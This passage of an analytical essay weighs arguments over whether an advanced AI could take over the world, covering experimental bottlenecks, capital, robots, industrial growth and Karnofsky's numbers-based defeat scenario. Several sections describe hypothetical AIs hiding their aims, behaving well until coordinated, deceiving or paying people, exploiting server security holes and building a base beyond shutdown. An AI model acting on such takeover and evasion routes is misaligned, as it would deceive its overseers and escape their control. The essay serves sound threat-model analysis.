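where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, so in ten seconds each apple would move just over a nanometre. (titotal gives a tenth of a nanometre, apparently because he left out the division, but a webcam could not detect either distance.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal says, nobody does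 such an experiment by accident.

The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to get. Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers learned from long records of telescope observations. The Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree, and astronomers had to photograph a solar eclipse to confirm it.

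### Data that fit many theories

Suppose the AI has established that the apple falls with constant acceleration. titotal lists several explanations for this: the camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything equally, or objects could carry some unseen property similar to electric charge. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple.

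Bayes' rule shows why more thought doesn't settle the matter. For two theories A and B,

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability if B is true)

If both theories predict exactly the same frames, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, however many frames of that kind the reasoner sees. For example, gravity might weaken with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, or with the cube. Over a fall of one metre, the apple's acceleration would increase by about three parts in ten million in the first case and five in the second, far too little for a webcam to measure. The reasoner needs an observation for which the two theories make different predictions that it can measure.

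A reasoner can still favour simple theories from the start. Yudkowsky relies on this when he writes that the physics of our universe "is not that complicated in an absolute sense". But the simplest theory of a falling apple is that things fall. titotal reveals that both pictures in his article are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that deduced either theory from them would have been wrong. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a later post about the same claim, suggests that even titotal overstates how many possible universes three images could rule out.

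Yudkowsky's literal claim is more defensible than titotal's version of it. One of titotal's rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, resembles Einstein's starting idea that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. So an AI that listed possible explanations might well include relativity, but it couldn't tell from the apple that relativity was the right one. Sometimes that wouldn't matter, because rival theories often give the same predictions for the case at hand. For example, engineers mainly used Newton's laws to send astronauts to the Moon, long after Einstein had replaced those laws.

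### The child in Athens

Ball imagines Aristotle raising an extremely intelligent child in ancient Greece. The child has far more data than three frames but no modern instruments. Ball uses the example against Yudkowsky's comparison of people facing a superintelligence to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". People in the 21st century have inherited the results of a great many experiments, but they have not had a thousand years' growth in intelligence. Ball is sure that Aristotle was more intelligent than him, and equally sure that he could beat Aristotle in a physics or biology test.

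The child could probably get a long way in mathematics, and further in physics than Ball's example suggests. Galileo studied acceleration by rolling balls down a slope and timing them with a water clock. The Greeks could have built both, but no one thought of the experiment, so an exceptional mind might have saved nearly 2,000 years. Ball is still right about most of modern science. Even an exceptional mind could not have seen bacteria without a microscope or measured the drift in Mercury's orbit without a telescope.

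A modern AI starts with a large share of what people have published, and AlphaFold's success suggests that those records can still contain a great deal that nobody has noticed. In 2020, this Google DeepMind program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Its developers had trained it on roughly 170,000 known structures, which laboratories had determined over about 50 years. No human had found an equally accurate way to predict the shapes from the same data. But AlphaFold could not have learned to do so without those decades of laboratory work.

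### Knowledge that is not in the records

Ball denies that all the world's knowledge is on the internet. He says that Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what TSMC knows, and that no single employee has all of the company's tacit knowledge.

Ball calls this a restatement of an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. In a 1945 essay, Hayek argued that a central planner cannot run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. For example, a shipper knows which vessel is half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is unreliable. Much of this knowledge would be out of date by the time anyone could report it.

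Hayek also explained how people manage without collecting all this knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. An AI can benefit from prices in the same way. If it has money, it can buy chips from TSMC without knowing how to make them. Hayek's argument therefore matters little for an AI that works through the existing economy. It matters much more for one that wants to do without people, since that AI would first have to acquire what they know.

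Tacit knowledge spreads, but slowly. New employees learn it by working beside experienced ones, and TSMC sent staff from Taiwan to help start its factory in Arizona. An AI that worked inside such a company for years, with access to its sensors and its employees' questions, could learn in a similar way, though it might not pick up everything.

### Designing without testing

At the end of *That Alien Message*, the humans discover that they are living in a simulation run by slow-witted aliens. They escape by designing molecular machines for the aliens' world and tricking an alien into assembling the first ones. The machines work, and the aliens never suspect anything. Yudkowsky has proposed that a real superintelligence could take over the world in a similar way, through molecular nanoengineering. The scenario assumes that an AI could design an entirely new technology by calculation and get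 it right with almost no testing.

Ball rejects this claim more firmly than any other. He thinks no amount of intelligence can replace trying things out, especially in complex systems such as living cells. titotal's argument about the apple gives a more specific reason. A calculation is only as good as the quantities put into it, and for a new technology many of those quantities are still unmeasured.

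Errors also accumulate in a design that nobody tests along the way. Suppose a machine has 20 new parts, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working as calculated. The chance that all 20 work is about 12 per cent. A designer who can test each part and replace the failures needs only about 22 attempts in total. A designer might still succeed without tests by using a better theory, which would raise the 90 per cent, and familiar parts where possible, but the calculations would have to be very accurate.

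Yudkowsky's story gives the humans two large advantages. They think so much faster than the aliens that three alien days last half a billion years for them. They also read the aliens' physics papers and learn "far more from their experiments than they had", so even in this fiction, some of the humans' knowledge depends on experiments the aliens did.

### Ways round the obstacle

Lermen denies that the case for danger depends on an AI making scientific breakthroughs without experiments, and points out that Yudkowsky has also described takeovers that don't involve such breakthroughs. This is a good answer for many scenarios, because persuading officials, stealing money or seizing existing weapons takes little new science. It doesn't help with scenarios in which the AI needs a technology that doesn't exist yet.

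An AI that needs new knowledge can run experiments, or get people to run them. Ball has promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel, because he thinks AI's predictions are worth little until someone tests them on a large scale. If companies and governments build such laboratories and put AI systems in charge of them, those systems will be able to learn much of what Ball says they can't deduce. They would have to run the experiments where the owners could see them, or disguise what the experiments were for.

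Better reasoning also reduces the number of experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely designs works. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If each test could show which half of the remaining designs contained the right one, ten would be enough. By Yudkowsky's own limit on information, even a superintelligence couldn't do noticeably better than ten with yes-or-no tests. Many real questions also can't be halved so neatly, and choosing experiments well doesn't shorten the ones that have to wait for cells to grow.

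### Evidence from laboratories

Recent results from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show both what calculation can achieve and where experiments are still needed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the company announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and had succeeded with 14 of them. Two outside laboratories did the tests, but Anthropic reported the results itself. The designs attached only weakly to one synthetic protein, as eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* notes. According to that article, AI can quickly reduce thousands of possibilities to a few promising candidates, but laboratory tests are still needed to find out which of them work. The results make it harder to claim that designs from a computer usually fail. But attaching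 to a target is a single property of a single molecule, which is far simpler than a machine with many new parts.

In September, Anthropic announced a discovery from its new biology laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months. One copy noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

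Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude discovered the system with only high-level direction from scientists. The sequences were already in a database, so Claude could find the pattern by thought alone. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and human scientists carry out all the experiments that might reveal it. Anthropic has published the results as a preprint, which other scientists have yet to review.

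Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude made the discovery on its own. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that his team had worked on the system for four years and had shared its research with Claude. He worries that this work may have entered Claude's training data, which Anthropic denies. If he is right, the case is much weaker evidence that AI can find new things in old data. But it would also mean that an AI company's model had absorbed unpublished knowledge because experts typed it in. Some of the scattered knowledge Hayek described would then be easier to collect than Ball assumes.

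The best evidence on the other side comes from a trial with people who had little or no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 participants eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). The models did very well on written biology tests, but they gave participants no clear advantage in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to show than to describe.

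The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

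Developers have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with any of them. The participants were also beginners, who could easily miss a mistake in the AI's advice or fail to ask the right question. An AI that directed experts or automated equipment would not have that problem. However, the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real beginner would first have to find. The trial is good evidence that written knowledge did not easily become practical skill in 2025, but it is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

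### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, because a theorem follows from its assumptions whatever the world is like. An AI can write a proof in a formal language, run a program that checks every step, and try again if the check fails. It learns in seconds whether the proof works, while a biologist may wait weeks for the result of an experiment. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. People are now arguing about research rather than contests, and The Irish Times mentions a dispute over OpenAI's mathematics similar to the one over the enzyme.

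Success in mathematics only partly carries over to science. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, about 60 years before Einstein used it to describe gravity. Yudkowsky cites this as a sign that pure thought can supply the right hypothesis in advance. But astronomers had to find out that our universe is curved, because Riemann's work could not show it.

Some practical skills are more like mathematics than biology in this respect. For example, an attacker with a copy of a program can immediately test ways to break into it, as often as necessary and without anyone noticing.

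## Capital, machines and time

An attacker looking for flaws in a program needs little more than a computer. Most other ways of changing the world also take land, machines, materials and people willing to do the work, which is why Ball says that intelligence does not remove the need for capital and physical action. An AI that designed a perfect factory overnight would still need money to build it, electricity to run it and time for construction.

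### Bottlenecks

The bottleneck of a process is its slowest necessary input, which limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and engineers now express it as a formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the original time goes on work that becomes s times faster, and the remaining work does not change, then

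overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 of those days' work 1,000 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the other ten remain, so the whole project runs about 10 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times faster. Halving the ten slow days as well would make it almost 20 times faster.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows the same effect. The company settled on its design in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. But earlier vaccines had usually taken years, and governments and companies shortened the slow part this time by overlapping the trial stages and paying for production before they knew the results. In Amdahl's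 law, the slow part is fixed, but people with enough money and a strong enough reason can often shorten it.

The law also allows large advantages. A company that worked ten times faster than its rivals would do a year's work in about five weeks. The formula describes a single project, but an AI with 1,000 copies could start 1,000 projects on the same day if it had enough equipment.

### AI as a normal technology

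In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society over decades, as those did. They also think people can and should stay in control of it.

Much of their case rests on the gap between inventing a method and changing an economy with it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: invention, innovation, and two stages of diffusion, the spread of a technology through society.

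| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability and the last steps to a usable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
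| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A model can do well at one stage and have little effect at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's daily work is different from the exam. Narayanan illustrates the last stage with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Most of the benefit came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

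Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey as evidence that people are adopting AI slowly too. It found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The corresponding increase in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour's work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

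*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to the comparison with personal computers that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from this survey. It argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are closer to AI, and that they spread in years rather than decades. It also points out that a survey of adults misses companies that build AI into their own software. Both objections are reasonable, and the survey is now more than two years old.

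Radiology is a better example for Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that official projections still show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because radiologists have an ability that AI lacks. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic adopted AI widely but still hired 55 per cent more radiologists. So even a correct forecast of AI's abilities may be a poor guide to how hospitals will use it.

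In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that the effects of AI will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. The essay is easy to mistake for a prediction that AI progress will stall. On their account, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how plausible their view seems. This is consistent, but only evidence about deployment can test their view, and that evidence takes years to accumulate.

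### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (what an AI can do) from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". A system might be able to run an electricity grid but have no power over one because nobody has connected it. In their guide, they write that many limits on an AI's power lie, and should lie, outside the system, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For the same reason, they do not expect AI that improves itself to become superintelligent.

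Narayanan and Kapoor think human power, too, comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. Ball's child in Athens would have had the intelligence without the tools. They regard AI as another tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

*AI is not normal technology* argues that this conclusion is true by construction. If the comparison is always with a human who has the AI, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human, even if the human adds nothing. In chess, after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing left to contribute.

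Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, the human can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they argue that few tasks are like chess, where speed of computation decides the result. In the slides, Narayanan gives writing as an example of a task with intrinsic limits, and medical research as one limited by missing knowledge. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. The near-tie between AI and professional forecasters in summer 2026 does not settle that prediction.

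Much of the economy is probably unlike chess, but for a takeover it matters which tasks are like it. An AI could be no better than people at writing novels or running clinical trials and still be far better at breaking into computers.

Other writers have separated intelligence from power without sharing the rest of this view. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, as it is commonly defined, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would be the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin perhaps the most intelligent ever. That is not what people mean by superintelligence.

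*AI is not normal technology* grants that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but points out that they hire physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, and an AI could hire people too. This weakens the argument from Stalin, but its main point still holds. Stalin's power depended on officials, soldiers and police carrying out his orders. An AI might win similar obedience through persuasion, payment or appointment, but it would not get it just by reasoning well.

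### A technology that can adopt itself

The most serious criticism of the comparison with electricity is that some of what slowed the spread of earlier technologies may not hold AI back as much. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, teach the workers or found a competing firm, but AI can already do parts of all these jobs. *AI is not normal technology* describes AI as the first technology that acts on the world with a mind of its own, given only a brief instruction.

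This is easiest to see in software. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that better general methods do not eliminate the work of building a product. Social media companies, they wrote, use increasingly general models to recommend posts, but still need perhaps a million lines of hand-written code around them. According to the critique, events have already falsified this, since some companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90 per cent of itself. Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their view, and in June 2026 they published an essay called *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (listed in *At a glance*). The two claims are compatible if AI writes the code while engineers decide what the code should do and take responsibility for the result.

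Few other industries could change as quickly as software, where programmers can install a new tool in minutes and undo most mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it have become obvious. A cleverer computer would not settle the disagreements over funding and procedure that keep the old equipment in use.

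New companies can avoid part of this problem. A firm that starts with AI systems in most of its jobs has no old routines to change, and if it charges less, its competitors have to copy it or lose customers. It still needs licences, suppliers and buyers, so it will face some delays.

The averages also matter less for takeover than for productivity. An AI seeking control might need access to only a few laboratories, data centres or military networks, and these could adopt AI long before the average business does. *AI is not normal technology* notes that the American armed forces already use AI widely, and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes".

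Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their case for safety rests on this argument rather than on slow adoption. In their guide, they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, and that a reader can accept one set without the other. If they are wrong about control, the decades needed to reorganise ordinary businesses would offer much less protection.

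*AI as Normal Technology* also holds that AI will eventually become very capable. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets it as predicting that systems close to human-level AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do. The post asks what will be left for human brains once machines have replaced them as they replaced muscle, and concludes that "normal" is the wrong word for such a future.

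### Using other people's factories

An AI can use an industrial base without owning one. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company without owning a chip factory. It designs its chips and pays TSMC and others to make them. Anyone with money can rent computers by the hour, order custom parts or hire a laboratory to run a test. If people connect an AI to this economy, it can do a great deal without rebuilding it from nothing, and Ball's obstacle becomes mostly a matter of getting money and permission.

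An AI could earn money by programming or trading, steal it, or receive it as a gift. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot with an account on the social network X, after it asked him for money. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the funds. Courts do not recognise an AI as a property owner, but a company or a willing person can hold the property and let the AI decide how to use it.

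Much larger sums go to AI without any scheming, because people want what it offers. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a project in which they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, more than triple the previous year's but far less than the planned investment. This gives some support to both sides. Investors were willing to pay for an enormous physical base for AI long before it had earned back the cost. But they could stop if they lost confidence, and the owners of the data centres, not the AI systems, decide how the machines are used.

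Another weakness of borrowed capital is that it depends on other people's cooperation. A bank can freeze an account, a cloud provider can close one, and power station workers can go home. An AI that wanted to get rid of humans would first have to replace everyone who keeps its computers running. One that wanted only to control humans could leave those workers in place, so this weakness protects people better from extinction than from takeover.

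### Electricity, chips and robots

Even a well-funded data centre can be ready long before the grid can supply it with electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use more than twice as much by 2030. It also reported that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

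Companies have found ways to shorten the wait. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It brought in mobile gas turbines to provide power that the local grid could not yet deliver. The turbines were expensive and drew complaints about pollution, but they cut the wait from years to months. Turbine makers also have backlogs, so turbines would become the next bottleneck if every developer did the same.

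Demand for chips can grow faster than factories can expand, as happened with memory. By late 2025, AI data centres were buying so much memory that prices rose sharply for everyone else. In December the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. A new memory factory takes years to build and equip. In the meantime, AI companies can get more chips by outbidding laptop and phone makers, but this doesn't increase the total supply.

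Robots are further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, their number doubles about every eight years. Lermen's grown-tiger scenario has a billion robots, about 214 times as many, which would take some 62 years to reach at 9 per cent annual growth. This comparison understates the gap, because the federation mostly counts arms and similar machines that repeat a few movements in a factory, while the robots in Lermen's scenario can go almost anywhere and do what people do.

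### Robots that build robots

The figure of 62 years applies if people go on making robots much as they do now. If robots made robots, the number of workers would grow along with the number of products. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the result an industrial explosion.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide the transformation into three phases. First, people do the physical work while AI directs them, perhaps through a headset that shows a beginner which bolt to turn. Autonomous machines then take over and build copies of themselves. In the last phase, machines assemble products with atomic precision, which is close to the molecular nanoengineering that Ball doubts an AI could invent without lengthy experiments. Davidson and MacAskill discuss an argument that physical industry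 could eventually double every week.

The physicist Damon Binder gives a more modest estimate in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as the ore, electricity and machinery bought by steelmakers, to estimate how fast these industries could grow together if labour were free. His main result is that they could double in size about once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. If the number of robots doubled that fast from its 2024 level, it would pass a billion in less than eight years.

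A rough calculation shows how productive the machines would have to be to achieve this. Suppose that all the world's buildings, roads and equipment are worth three and a half years of output. If people consumed nothing, put all output into new capital and lost 5 per cent of the old capital to wear each year, the stock would grow by about 24 per cent a year and double in a little over three years. For the stock to double in one year, each unit of capital would have to produce nearly four times as much.

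The estimate is plausible for the question it is meant to answer. Much of today's capital consists of houses, schools and shops, which a robot economy would not have to copy, and many factories stand idle at night. Binder also argues that people building in a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure, because nobody needs a warehouse to last 50 years if a far better one will replace it in two.

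But the sceptics dispute most of the assumptions behind the question. Labour becomes free only when machines can do every necessary job, including repairs in awkward places and work that depends on TSMC's unwritten knowledge. Amdahl's reasoning also applies to growth. If the number of robots could double every year but chip output took three years to double, the number of robots would soon double only every three years too, unless someone redesigned them to need fewer chips. No factory today makes a complete copy of itself, so nobody can check the estimate against a working example.

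Living things show that much faster copying is possible, since some bacteria double in less than half an hour. But bacteria grow that fast in warm, wet places full of ready-made nutrients, whereas a robot factory has to refine its own steel. Energy would also limit growth. People use about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at several thousand times that rate, so an industry that started at today's energy use would need all of that sunlight after about 12 or 13 doublings. That takes more than a decade with annual doubling and about three months with weekly doubling, so the fastest rates could not last long on Earth.

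Mines, power lines and factories that doubled every year would be hard to hide, because they would be visible from orbit and their owners would have to approve each expansion. An industrial explosion therefore seems more likely to come from governments and companies that deliberately build the machines and later lose control of them than from a secret AI that builds an army. The first phase would be easier to hide, because people who take instructions through a headset may not know who wrote them or what the finished product is for.

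### Delay and prevention

Very few of the obstacles to an AI's physical power are limits set by the laws of nature. Those few include the supply of sunlight and the minimum amount of heat that industry must get rid of. Obstacles such as a factory that takes five years to build, a robot that needs better hands or a hospital that needs new rules are only delays, because people already know that factories, skilled hands and new rules can exist. To show that such an obstacle prevents a takeover, a critic has to explain why it would still be there when the AI needed to get past it.

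A bottleneck that only delays an AI can sometimes protect people almost as well as one that blocks it completely. Suppose that an AI is working secretly towards control, and that each month people have a 5 per cent chance of finding out and stopping it. A plan that takes a year has about a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of not being stopped. If a bottleneck stretches the plan to ten years, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

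If people instead trust the AI and want it to succeed, it has nothing to hide, each new factory or contract makes it more useful, and waiting ten years adds to its power without adding much to its risk. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related argument that slow change need not be ordinary change, though it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

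Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that slow deployment gives people many chances to decide what AI may control, and that people can deliberately keep some of the limits. This is true, but such limits last only as long as people keep choosing them. Forethought argues that competition makes such restraint unstable. A country that kept AI out of its factories while a rival let it in would fall behind in output, and eventually in weapons.

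## How much advantage over humans is enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone, even if no single AI were cleverer than a capable person. A country that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to run as many AI workers as it can afford.

### Karnofsky's argument

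Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would try and asks whether they would win, supposing that people, for some strange reason, keep building AI systems that plan to overthrow them.

Bostrom described a superintelligence that could break into software all over the world, manipulate people and invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky thinks AI that can only do what a person can do while working remotely from a computer could defeat humans without such powers, because there would be so many copies of it. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer that has just trained its first human-level AI can run an enormous number of copies on the same computers. The copies can earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to fit more copies onto each one.

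The AIs also have to share an aim. Karnofsky expects them to wait, as people planning a revolution do, because an isolated rebellion would fail. Meanwhile, their good behaviour leads people to build more of them and trust them with more. People might catch a few stealing or lying, but he doubts this would make the world give up AI.

Humans could still switch off the servers, so the systems need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run computers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. He suggests several ways to get one. People whom the AIs had deceived, threatened or paid could rent the buildings, which would then officially be human property. The AIs could exploit security holes in a company's servers and work for themselves while seeming to work for the company. If they already operated drones and other weapons, they could defend some territory or make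 a deal with a government. Once the base had enough weapons and human friends, other countries would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small states.

Karnofsky doubts that running only a few AIs would help much. If one escaped, it would find spare computing power everywhere and hardly any competition for it, a situation the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

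### Counting the copies

Karnofsky takes most of his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power AI might need to transform the world. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ operations (single additions or multiplications) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

copies running for a year = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million

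This is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and, by his estimate, more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The result depends on the accuracy of both inputs. Cotra's central estimate of the running cost was ten times higher, which alone would reduce the number to 32 million.

Few developers still publish the numbers needed to check this against real systems, but Meta published them for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model it released in 2024. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To generate one token, the model performs about two operations for each of its 405 billion parameters, or 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations. If a copy generates ten tokens per second, roughly three times the speed of speech, it needs 8.1 × 10¹² operations per second. The computation used for training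 would run only about 150,000 copies for a year.

A larger model of the same kind wouldn't change this number. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, and running takes about two, so the computing power used for training can generate about three tokens for every token in the training text. Reaching 317 million copies this way would take about 2,000 times as much text, more than people have ever written. Reinforcement learning loosens this limit, because developers can spend more computing power on training without finding more text.

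So the ratio for recent models does not support Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies. But 150,000 copies that never sleep would work as many hours as about 700,000 full-time employees. Developers also own far more computers than a single training run uses, so a company with the first human-level AI could probably run millions of copies if it gave up its other work.

Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could live in a small space, perhaps underground. For the largest populations, this is doubtful because of the electricity they would need. An Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws 700 watts. By Karnofsky's figures, 317 million copies would need about 32 million such chips and 22 gigawatts, the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors. The 150,000 copies of Llama would need only a few thousand chips, allowing for the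 inefficiency of real computers, and would fit in one building. Unless chips became far more efficient, a base small enough to hide would therefore hold about as many AI workers as a large company has employees.

### Quality, speed, number and coordination

An AI can have an advantage over humans because each of its thoughts is better, because it thinks faster, because it has many copies, or because those copies work together better than people do. These advantages suit different tasks, and one often can't make up for the lack of another.

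Better thinking matters most where progress depends on a few brilliant people. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives the example of mathematical problems graded by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level nine and nobody can solve one at level ten, an AI that solves a ten has overtaken all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. Other achievements depend on many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, occupied 100,000 people for several years, and Grace points out that adding John von Neumann, who was famously brilliant, did not make all that labor unnecessary.

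A mind that runs 100 times faster than a person's can do 200 days' thinking over a weekend. This is a great advantage against people who have to confer before they respond. Speed of thought helps much less with physical work. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, accepts that a million AIs thinking at this speed would design a rocket much faster than human engineers, but says that somebody would still have to build and test it.

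Having more people or AIs helps when the work can be divided. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The crowd had some strong advisers, but its moves did not improve in proportion to its size. Copies of one AI have the further weakness that they tend to share blind spots, so if one overlooks a flaw in a plan, a thousand others may too.

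Grace thinks that human power comes largely from coordination and shared knowledge. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average 21st-century American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has banks, messaging and the discoveries of everyone who lived between Alice's time and his. An AI as clever as a person but without access to any of this would be about as powerful as Alice. But Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily beat humans both at extracting the knowledge people have recorded and at coordinating with one another.

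In a comment on the essay by Heninger and Johnson, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example that combines all four advantages. He expects that people will eventually be able to build an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed, working together and controlling trillions of robot bodies. Such an AI would do more than 100,000 times as much thinking each day as everyone now alive. It still would not be omniscient, since it could predict the path of Heninger's pinball for only a few more bounces than humans can.

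The example shows that there is a lot of room between human ability and omniscience, which is all Byrnes meant it to show. But it is a poor guide to what might happen soon. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so even if the AI's hardware were as efficient as a brain, it would need 20,000 terawatts, about a thousand times humanity's present energy use.

### Whether cleverness wins

Grace also doubts that the more intelligent side usually wins. People with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and elephants don't control gnats, though they are more intelligent. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh a rival's advantage in all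 of these.

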